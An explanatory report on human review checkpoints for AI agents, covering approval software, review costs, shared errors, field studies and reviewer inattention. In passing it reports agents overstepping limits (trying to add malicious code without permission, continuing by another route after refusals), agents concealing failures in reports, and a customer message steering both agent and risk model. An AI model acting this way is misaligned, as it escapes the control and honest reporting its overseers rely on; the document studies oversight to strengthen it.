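# Human-in-the-loop review in AI workflows: what checkpoints achieve, why they fail, and how to assign decision rights instead

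## What a human-in-the-loop checkpoint is

A human-in-the-loop checkpoint is a point in a workflow where the work stops until a person approves, changes or rejects what an AI system proposes. A workflow is a repeated sequence of steps, some done by people and the rest by software, that turns a request into an outcome. Companies increasingly give some of those steps to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps by themselves, using tools that change things in the world, such as a database or a payment system. An agent can do damage by mistake, and the most obvious precaution is to have a person approve its actions first. Governments ask for this too. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, wants organisations to define when an agent needs human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

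Suppose an online retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a day. An AI agent reads each customer's message, checks the order and delivery records against the refund policy, and proposes a full refund, a partial refund or no refund. No decision takes effect until an employee approves it. One employee reviewing all 1,000 requests in an eight-hour shift would have just under 29 seconds for each. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, lists sending every agent action to a person for review as a common mistake in agent design. It cites approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up.

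### The parts of a checkpoint

A checkpoint needs a trigger, a rule for when the agent must stop. The retailer's rule is that every proposal triggers a review. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) distinguishes triggers that designers fix in advance from reviews that the agent requests while it works, and its demonstration software supports both. An agent requests a review only if it detects a problem, so such requests can't be the only protection against an agent that is confidently wrong. Fixed triggers can also fail if a language model applies them. AWS warns against relying on a model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent to judge how risky a request is. A customer could write a message that leads the agent to pay and the risk model to allow the payment. AWS recommends that ordinary rule-based code make the final decision.

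The pause usually covers only some of the agent's actions. LangChain makes software for building agents, and its *Human-in-the-loop* gives the example of an agent that tries to read a table, write a file and delete rows from a database in a single turn. The read goes ahead at once, while the write and the deletion each wait for a person's decision. The refund agent could likewise keep looking up orders while a payment waits.

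A checkpoint also determines what the reviewer sees. LangChain's standard message contains only the tool's name and the values the agent would pass to it. For the retailer, that might be an order number and a sum of $84, which would let a reviewer judge whether the amount is absurd but not much more. AWS lists giving reviewers too little context as another common mistake. It advises storing the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the likely consequences before notifying anyone, and highlighting the factors that decide the case so that the reviewer doesn't have to search through raw logs.

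LangChain gives the reviewer up to four choices. Approving runs the action as the agent proposed it. Editing runs it with different values, such as $48 instead of $84 if the agent swapped the digits, and the software tells the agent about the change so that it doesn't repeat the original action. Rejecting cancels the action and gives the agent a reason. Responding answers a question from the agent, such as "does the customer still have the box?", and the answer takes the place of a tool's result. Responding is easy to misuse because the software treats every response as a success. If a reviewer responds to a proposed payment with "no, don't pay this", the agent receives a record that the payment tool ran successfully and returned those words. None of the four choices lets a reviewer question the agent while keeping the proposal open; the closest option is to reject it with a message.

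Some systems also let the reviewer approve an action and all similar ones from then on. AWS accepts this for routine operations, provided each permission covers a narrow pattern and someone can revoke it. The reviewer then decides once, when granting the permission, rather than case by case.

Reviewers also go home, fall ill and miss notifications, so a checkpoint needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. AWS recommends setting a time limit, then passing the request to a second reviewer or a manager, with a safe fallback if nobody responds, typically blocking the action. Who may approve in a colleague's absence is a matter of decision rights, the recognised powers to take particular steps in a decision. At the retailer, blocking means that a customer waits for money. Approving by default would avoid that delay, but it would let requests through without review on the days when the queue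 is longest.

The last part is the log, which AWS wants to record the action, who reviewed it, when the request was sent and answered, the reviewer's decision, and whether the case was passed to anyone else.

### How agent software provides the pause

LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents, has a function called interrupt. According to LangChain, when a program reaches this function, LangGraph saves the state of the work, sends the question to the reviewer's application, and waits indefinitely for an answer. The program then receives the answer as the function's result and continues.

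LangGraph resumes by rerunning the whole step from its beginning rather than continuing from the line where it paused, so any code before the pause runs again. If the retailer's software creates a refund record and then asks for approval within the same step, it will create a second record when the answer arrives. Circumstances can also change during a long wait, and LangChain tells programmers to check prices, stock and policies again before acting. For example, a customer whose refund sat in the queue all weekend may already have got the money back from the bank.

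A checkpoint can also fail when its trigger is conditional. LangChain's software evaluates the condition when the agent proposes an action and again after the reviewer answers. If the condition no longer holds the second time, the action runs even if the reviewer rejected it. Suppose the retailer reviews only payments made outside office hours. If the agent proposes a payment at seven in the morning and an employee rejects it at ten, the payment still goes out. LangChain's documentation tells programmers to write conditions that always give the same result for the same action.

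Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, offers two tiers of human control. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates both with an assistant that employees use to book time off. In the simpler tier, user confirmation, the employee sees the request the agent is about to submit and presses Confirm or Reject. In the other, return of control, the agent prepares the request but doesn't submit it. The employee gets a form with the number of days and the start date, notices that the leave begins on a Sunday, and corrects the date before the application submits the request.

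If someone edits a request at the checkpoint, the agent's earlier check no longer covers it. For example, the agent may have checked an employee's request for three days against a balance of five. If the employee then changes the three to 100, only the application's own validation can stop the request. A retailer that lets reviewers edit refunds needs a limit in the payment system for the same reason.

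In both tiers, the person who approves is normally the person using the application. That suits an employee booking leave, but it would not suit the retailer, because customers would be confirming their own refunds. For a separate reviewer, AWS suggests Step Functions, another of its services. The workflow issues a token and pauses, an approval application shows the case to an employee, and the application returns the token with a success or a failure. AWS closed Bedrock Agents to new customers as of 30 July 2026, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. Existing customers keep access, and the replacement, AgentCore, has an equivalent of return of control.

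The checkpoint software works equally well, and fills its log, whether or not anyone thinks about the decisions. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran their demonstration software 150 times with a script that approved everything in place of the reviewer, so that the runs could finish unattended. This was a reasonable way to test the interception.

### Approving a plan, an action or a finished product

A person can review a workflow at several points and will see something different at each. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a trade-off in which someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of one action, while someone who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

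At the retailer, the agent might submit a plan to refund everyone whose parcel went missing in last week's storm, without asking for photographs. A manager can judge whether that policy is sensible, which would be impossible from a single $84 payment. But the manager can't foresee from the plan that the agent will later match one customer to the wrong order. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced software developers mistakenly treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what the agent would do.

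An employee who approves payments one at a time can catch an incorrect one, given enough context and time, but can't easily see patterns across them. For example, five claims from the same address look unremarkable if they arrive an hour apart among a hundred others.

Someone who reviews the finished product, here the day's complete list of refunds, can best see patterns and totals. The reviewer can strike out the five claims while the list is still a draft, but can only try to get the money back once the agent has paid. Zhu and Cai call it notification rather than control when an agent asks only after doing something irreversible. The finished product also may not show how the agent arrived at it, and Mitchell and colleagues point to agents that concealed their failures in their reports.

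### Arrangements that resemble a checkpoint

People use "human in the loop" for several other arrangements, which differ mainly in when the person acts.

| Arrangement | At the retailer | When the person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | An employee approves each refund | Before the payment |
| Human on the loop | The agent pays by itself while an employee watches and can stop it | During the work |
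| Audit after the fact | An employee re-examines a sample of last month's refunds | After the payment |
| Appeal | A customer contests a refusal | After the decision, if the customer objects |
| Labelling training data | People mark old requests as "refund due" or "not due" to train the AI | Before the agent handles live requests |

A human-in-the-loop checkpoint holds a refund until an employee approves it. With a human on the loop, the employee only supervises, so the agent pays the refund unless the employee steps in, even if the employee isn't watching. How much the employee can prevent depends on how quickly payments go through. If they are instant, an employee who spots a bad payment can stop only later ones.

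An audit comes too late to affect the refunds it covers, but it can change how the retailer handles later ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that auditors also compare an agent's summary of its work with the raw record of its actions. Appeals involve the person affected, whom every other row of the table leaves out. Zhu and Cai argue that people who bear the consequences of an agent's actions, without having chosen or operated it, need notice, a way to contest the outcome and an institution that is accountable for it. Appeals are more likely to reveal some errors than others, because a customer wrongly refused a refund may complain, while one who received $840 instead of $84 probably won't.

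### Where the phrase comes from

The "loop" in "human in the loop" was originally a control loop. A pilot reads an instrument and moves the controls, the aircraft responds, the instrument changes, and the pilot reads it again. McRuer and Krendel (1962), in *The Man-Machine System Concept*, described such systems as closed loops made up of a machine and an actively participating human operator, and tried to model the operator with engineering tools. A chemical plant operator who watches gauges and adjusts valves has the same role. Both people are working components that the system needs in order to function, and neither is approving anything.

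In weapons, the loop runs from detecting a target to firing at it, and the issue is who authorises the shot. A US Air Force planning document of May 2009 predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring decisions as the system carried them out. A blog post, *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?*, gives staffing as the motive, because the plan would have cut the pilots needed for fifty combat air patrols from 570 to 150. In 2012 Bonnie Docherty, writing for Human Rights Watch, turned the terms into a formal classification, which LIMSWiki's *Human in the loop* summarises. A person in the loop must start the weapon's action, a person on the loop may abort it, and a person out of the loop takes no part.

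Machine learning supplied a third meaning, in which people label training data and correct a model's mistakes to improve it. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, thinks the phrase properly belongs to machine learning and that its use for weapons is a recent borrowing, meant to reassure. The dates don't support that history, since the Air Force was using the phrase in 2009. His complaint that the phrase is vague is better founded. The Phalanx naval gun, in service since 1980, has an automatic mode in which it can find, track and fire at a target without a person approving each shot, because an incoming missile leaves only two or three seconds to react. Saxton notes that the US directive on autonomous weapons doesn't use the phrase and instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

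Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, argue that these terms carried ethical assumptions from their earlier settings when AI developers adopted them to describe oversight. With AI agents, the three meanings have merged. Mitchell and colleagues describe a user who must prevent unintended harm (as in aviation), authorise consequential actions (as with weapons), and supply feedback that developers can use for training (as in machine learning). The retailer's employee may do all three by clicking "approve" once, in under 29 seconds.

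### Catch rate and wrongful rejection rate

Two rates describe how well a reviewer separates good proposals from bad ones. The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful proposals the reviewer stops or corrects. The wrongful rejection rate is the share of sound proposals the reviewer stops.

If 50 of the retailer's 1,000 daily proposals are wrong and an employee stops 40 of them, the catch rate is 80%. If the employee also stops 19 of the 950 sound proposals, the wrongful rejection rate is 2%. Neither rate means much alone, because approving everything gives a perfect wrongful rejection rate of 0% but catches no errors, while rejecting everything raises both rates to 100%.

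The log doesn't contain either number. It shows that this employee approved 941 proposals and stopped 59. A colleague who stopped 59 proposals at random would produce the same totals, but would catch only about three of the 50 errors and delay about 56 customers for no reason. To tell the two employees apart, the retailer needs another way to find out which proposals were wrong.

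## When a review step prevents harm

A checkpoint can stop a mistake before it causes harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that tried to add malicious code to a public software project without permission during a test. A human reviewer rejected the code. Many organisations rely on human judgement in this way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

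A reviewer can prevent harm only if they have or can find some evidence that the AI's proposal is wrong, have time to examine it, and have the power to reject the proposal. The AI must also make enough serious mistakes to justify the effort of checking its sound proposals.

### What a review is for

Organisations have a person review an AI's decisions for at least five reasons, and one review step rarely serves them all. The most familiar reason is to catch errors, as when the retailer's employee looks at the same order record as the agent and notices that the agent proposed $840 instead of $84.

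A reviewer may also add facts that the system lacks. For example, the employee might know from a phone call that a driver left a van-load of parcels at the wrong depot. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives this as a reason to let judges override an algorithm, since some highly relevant facts, including morally relevant ones, aren't readily available for training it. An employee who sees only an order number and a sum has no such facts to add.

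Authorising means using a power that the AI doesn't have. Zhu and Cai distinguish the person or institution that grants an agent its authority from the operator who may approve its actions on their behalf. Suppose the retailer's finance director lets employees approve refunds of up to $500. An employee can check an $800 refund carefully but can't authorise it, while a manager with a higher limit can authorise it without reading it, and so without catching any errors.

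Review can also make a particular person responsible for the decision. Logging a reviewer's name assigns that responsibility formally, even if the reviewer had no way to spot the problem.

Finally, a review can give the affected person a hearing. A customer might want to explain why the photograph shows an unbroken box. A fair hearing is valuable to the customer even if they lose. An employee who reads only the agent's summary may reach the right answer without hearing from the customer at all.

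The law sometimes requires review to serve one of these purposes, whether or not it serves the others. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies a US child-protection agency that must have evidence other than an algorithm's score before it investigates a family. A more accurate algorithm wouldn't remove that requirement. A retailer whose customers expect a hearing might likewise keep a review step that loses money, but it should then check that they get one.

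### What a review costs and saves

The retailer can calculate whether using review to catch errors saves money. Suppose the agent has improved and only 2% of its 1,000 daily proposals are wrong, each costing $200 if it goes through. Each review takes two minutes of an employee's time at $36 an hour, so it costs $1.20. The reviewer also rejects 1% of the sound proposals, and each wrongful rejection costs $30 in delay, correspondence and lost goodwill.

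With a catch rate of 60%, the reviewer stops 12 of the 20 errors and saves $2,400. The reviews cost $1,200 and the 9.8 wrongful rejections cost $294, so the retailer gains $906 a day. At a catch rate of 13.6%, a figure from research on why reviewers approve almost everything, the saving falls to $544 while the costs stay the same. The retailer then loses $950 a day compared with having no review. It breaks even at a catch rate of about 37%.

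In general, review pays if

p × c × L > k + (1 − p) × w × D

where p is the share of proposals that are wrong, c is the catch rate, L is the loss from a wrong proposal that goes through, k is the cost of a review, w is the wrongful rejection rate, and D is the cost of a wrongful rejection. The left side is the average saving per proposal and the right side is the average cost. Dividing both sides by p × L gives the catch rate that the reviewer has to beat:

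c > (k + (1 − p) × w × D) / (p × L)

For the retailer, this is $1.494 divided by $4, or 37.35%.

The required catch rate rises as the AI improves. If the agent's error rate fell below about 0.75%, even a reviewer who caught every error would cost more than they saved, because there would be too few errors to catch. The required rate falls when each error causes a larger loss. If each error cost $2,000, a catch rate of 3.7% would be enough, and the reviewer who catches 13.6% would save much more than they cost. This is the economic reason to select cases for review by risk.

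Faster reviews don't necessarily help. A 29-second review would cost about 29 cents, which would lower the break-even catch rate to roughly 15%. But the reviewer would probably catch less too, and at a catch rate of 13.6% the retailer would still lose a little money.

The AI's average accuracy doesn't determine how much review it needs either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%, probably because some systems make it easier to tell which of their answers are doubtful.

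The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who stops an error corrects it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) treats stopping and correcting an error as separate steps in a simulation of SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. AI flags 80% of the detectable errors and people correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. When the simulation lowered human correction to 60%, 17 jurisdictions reached its target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 24 reached it by adding ordinary review. Lowering the AI's detection rate to 60% instead gave almost the same result, 17 and 25.

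The catch rate in the inequality should also give more weight to expensive errors. A reviewer who catches only the cheapest 60% of the retailer's errors saves much less than $2,400.

### Adding a second approver

Adding another reviewer may help the retailer catch more errors, depending on how it combines the reviewers' opinions. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of organising judges who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every judge approves it. In a polyarchy, a project that one judge rejects goes to the next, and any one judge's approval is enough.

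The mathematics appears in a 1985 discussion paper with the same title. Suppose each of two judges independently approves a certain project with probability q. The hierarchy, which requires both approvals, accepts it with probability q². The polyarchy, which requires only one, accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − q)². The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2q(1 − q), whether the project is good or bad. Requiring another approval therefore stops more projects, both good and bad, while giving rejected projects a second chance lets more of both through.

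The table applies the two rules to the retailer. Each reviewer has a 60% catch rate and a 1% wrongful rejection rate, and their mistakes are independent. The second reviewer reads only what the first approved if both must approve, and only what the first rejected if either can approve.

| Rule | Errors stopped, of 20 | Sound refunds refused, of 980 | Reviews a day | Net gain a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
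| One reviewer | 12 | 9.8 | 1,000 | $906 |
| Both must approve | 16.8 | 19.5 | 1,978 | $401 |
| Either can approve | 7.2 | 0.1 | 1,022 | $211 |

Requiring both approvals raises the catch rate from 60% to 84% but leaves the retailer with less money than using one reviewer. The second reviewer has to read 978 proposals to look for the eight remaining errors, and would need to catch about 92% of those errors to be worth the expense.

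Sah and Stiglitz explain the choice between the two rules by asking what to do when judges disagree. If two people read every refund, they would disagree about roughly 19 sound ones and 10 wrong ones a day. Paying all the disputed refunds would avoid about $580 in wrongful rejections but lose $1,920 on the wrong ones, so the retailer should refuse them. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, it should pay the disputed refunds if turning away a deserving customer costs more than about $99. An appeal for refused customers works like the polyarchy, and makes most sense where a wrongful refusal does serious harm.

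Judges may also change their behaviour when someone else is checking. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, it is rational for judges who choose their own standards to be more lenient in a hierarchy, because each knows that the other also screens the project. The retailer therefore can't assume that someone who catches 60% of errors alone will catch as many when a colleague checks after them. Sah and Stiglitz's later paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), analyses how many evaluators an organisation should have when each extra evaluation costs something.

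### Shared blind spots

The 84% figure holds only if the errors one reviewer misses are no harder than any others for the next reviewer to catch. In practice, a forgery good enough to fool one employee will often fool another. Suppose ten of the day's errors are typing mistakes, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and ten are forged photographs, which each catches 30% of the time. Either reviewer working alone would still catch 60% of the errors. But the first reviewer misses one typing mistake and seven forgeries on average, and the second catches only three of those eight errors, instead of nearly five. Together they catch 75% of the errors.

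Software engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, even for programs with different designs.

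A checkpoint has the same weakness, because the AI and its reviewer form a hierarchy of two. Amoei and colleagues give a hypothetical example of 1,000 medical cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 80 cases, only the AI is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15, so the clinician makes 95 errors and the AI makes 75. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, roughly half as many as in the example. A clinician checking the AI would therefore be right, using their own unaided judgement, in only 60 of the AI's 75 errors (80%), compared with 90.5% if the errors were independent.

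Showing that two sets of errors are independent takes a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital could set a limit of 1.2 times the expected number of shared errors and require an audit to show with confidence that the true figure is lower. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

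Physicians who review an AI's diagnoses may be unable to catch its errors. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared two groups of physicians with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 cases, counting a group as right on a case if more than half of its diagnoses were correct. Both groups were wrong in all four cases that the AI got wrong, so their unaided diagnoses would have given them no basis for correcting it. The AI would still have been a useful check on the physicians in this study, because it was right in 13 cases that both groups got wrong. With its help, the number of cases that everyone diagnosed correctly rose from 16 to 27.

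People may still be a better check on an AI than another AI. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases. According to Amoei and colleagues, the physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' did from each other. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) pairs each claim with its complement to find a minimum level of shared error without knowing the right answers. For most pairs of models, that minimum was above zero.

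Shared evidence can also make a reviewer too confident. If the agent and the employee both rely on a courier's record that says "not delivered", their agreement gives the retailer no further evidence that the record is right. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats an AI's advice as independent when it partly repeats what the person already knows. The person counts the shared evidence twice, which can do more harm than the new information in the advice does good. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, while a strong enough one improves them. With high overlap, it is always better for either the person or the AI to decide alone.

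Two parties who would make different errors independently can also end up making the same ones if one sees the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial. The AI's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, and in 3% when it answered first.

### Reviewers in child protection and the courts

Some early field evidence for human review came from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline workers a statistical tool that scored each reported family's risk from 1 to 20. The workers decided which reports to investigate. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would end up in care, it marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The tool miscalculated some of its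 inputs, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced. Workers investigated 66% of all reports marked mandatory, compared with 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The agency then opened or continued services for more than half of the underestimated families it investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

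The workers weren't following the scores blindly, but they still investigated most of the wrongly marked families. The study was retrospective, and many of the miscalculations were small. A score counted as "wrong" if it differed from the tool's corrected score, which could also misjudge the risk to a child. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers heard the original calls and could look up the county's records. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A reviewer who sees only an agent's summary has neither source of information, and a new employee may never have done the job without AI.

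Grimon and Mills later ran a randomised trial of a similar tool, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers could consult the tool for some reports but not for others. Access to the tool reduced children's injury-related hospital admissions by 21%, even though the teams investigated the same share of reports. The tool used only past records, while the workers also knew about the current allegation. The workers didn't simply investigate more high-scoring children. Most of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where they expressed uncertainty in their notes.

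The trial randomised access to the tool, not human involvement, so it is better evidence for giving social workers an algorithm than for having them check one. The law didn't allow the algorithm to decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have done, using assumptions that favoured it. The teams with the tool did better than the algorithm alone under realistic assumptions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

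The record in criminal courts is less encouraging. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people are usually wrong about when to depart from an algorithm's advice, and cites US judges who often detained defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews later work, including the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court. In that trial, decisions followed the algorithm's recommendation 70% of the time, but error rates were no different with the algorithm than without it. Grimon and Mills note that the trial covered only one judge.

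Judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but only some of them knew which facts mattered. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which a minority outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely than their colleagues to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address did little to predict whether a defendant would misbehave.

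### People with AI against the better of the two alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, much as a reviewer does at a checkpoint.

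The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, so people changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

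Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments.

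Most of the experiments behind these averages measured quality or accuracy, but a checkpoint may be there to prevent expensive mistakes, so the averages don't show that checkpoints are useless. Suppose the retailer's reviewer catches 40% of the 20 wrong refunds the agent would make each day. The reviewer lets the other 12 through and rejects 9.8 sound ones, for a total of nearly 22 mistakes. Accuracy falls, but the retailer still gains $106 a day, because a wrong refund costs far more than a wrongful rejection.

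In the newer analysis, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling separate parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation across very different experiments. Their 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, too few to establish a benefit.

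## Why reviewers approve almost everything

The retailer's reviewer has to catch about 37% of the agent's errors to be worth the cost. People who approve an agent's actions one at a time may catch far fewer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, reports an experiment in which such reviewers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic could measure this because it knew which commands were dangerous.

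### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs software on a user's computer. In its manual mode, it shows a permission prompt and waits for approval before it acts. Anthropic wanted to know whether automatically screening each action before it runs would be at least as safe as having a typical user answer those prompts.

The company used a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being evaluated. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

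The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check stopped 937 (89%). The rest of the table follows from Anthropic's figures for the cases where the two disagreed.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5%. Adding their rejections to the check's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too, much like the retailer's forged photographs.

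Testers also did worse as their sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat.

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points. The setting is a bigger source of doubt. Testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command would appear. If testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

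Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and published the results while announcing that the automated check would become the default. It did not report how often the testers or the check wrongly rejected commands in the experiment, which makes the catch rates harder to interpret. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the testers' result easy to believe. In his post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that the check resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

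Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent did something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose which mode to use, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

### What a high approval rate shows

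In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the commands deserved rejection. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The company contrasts this with plans, in which Claude Code describes what it intends to do before starting, and which users reject 39% of the time. Users may well read plans more carefully, but they also have more reasons to reject them. A user might want a different approach to the whole task, but has little reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder. The two rates would probably differ even if people paid equal attention to both. The experiment is better evidence of inattention because every planted command should have been rejected.

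Many users have turned off some of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about agents working with files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt lacked the information the user needed to make an informed choice. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but its effect depends on a file that the prompt doesn't show, so even a fully alert person could approve it without knowing what it would do.

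Rejecting a command also takes more effort than approving it, and may achieve less than the reviewer hopes. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. They couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set. According to the study, repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so they aren't good evidence of growing trust.

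### Long watches

Psychologists studied this kind of inattention long before AI agents existed. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers looking for German submarines missed more and more signals as their patrols went on, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked for help, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a laboratory version of the task called the Clock Test. Participants watched a simulated display for two hours, looking for occasional signals. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Research Council, their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly.

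Researchers call this the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, at least half of the total decline came in the first 15 minutes. Mackworth found that feedback on performance or an interruption, such as a phone call or a half-hour break, could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). A retailer that emails its reviewers a reminder to concentrate shouldn't expect it to help much.

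People can get worse over time at spotting rare targets, but improve with practice when targets are common. Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021), in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, asked people to watch dots moving towards an object and press a button if a dot failed to turn away. Participants spent about half an hour on this with frequent targets and half an hour with rare ones. When 50% of the relevant dots needed a response, the share that people missed fell from 29% in the first block to about 17%. When only 6% did, misses rose from 40% to as much as 76%. The 76% is imprecise because each short block had just two of these rare targets, but the miss rates moved in opposite directions in the two conditions.

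The retailer's employee is in some ways better off than a radar observer, because each refund requires a decision and doesn't disappear if the employee looks away. But only 2% of the proposals are wrong, so errors are even rarer than the rare targets in that experiment.

### Rare errors

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even when they haven't been watching for long. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

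Experts have the same problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of these cancers during routine work than in that session.

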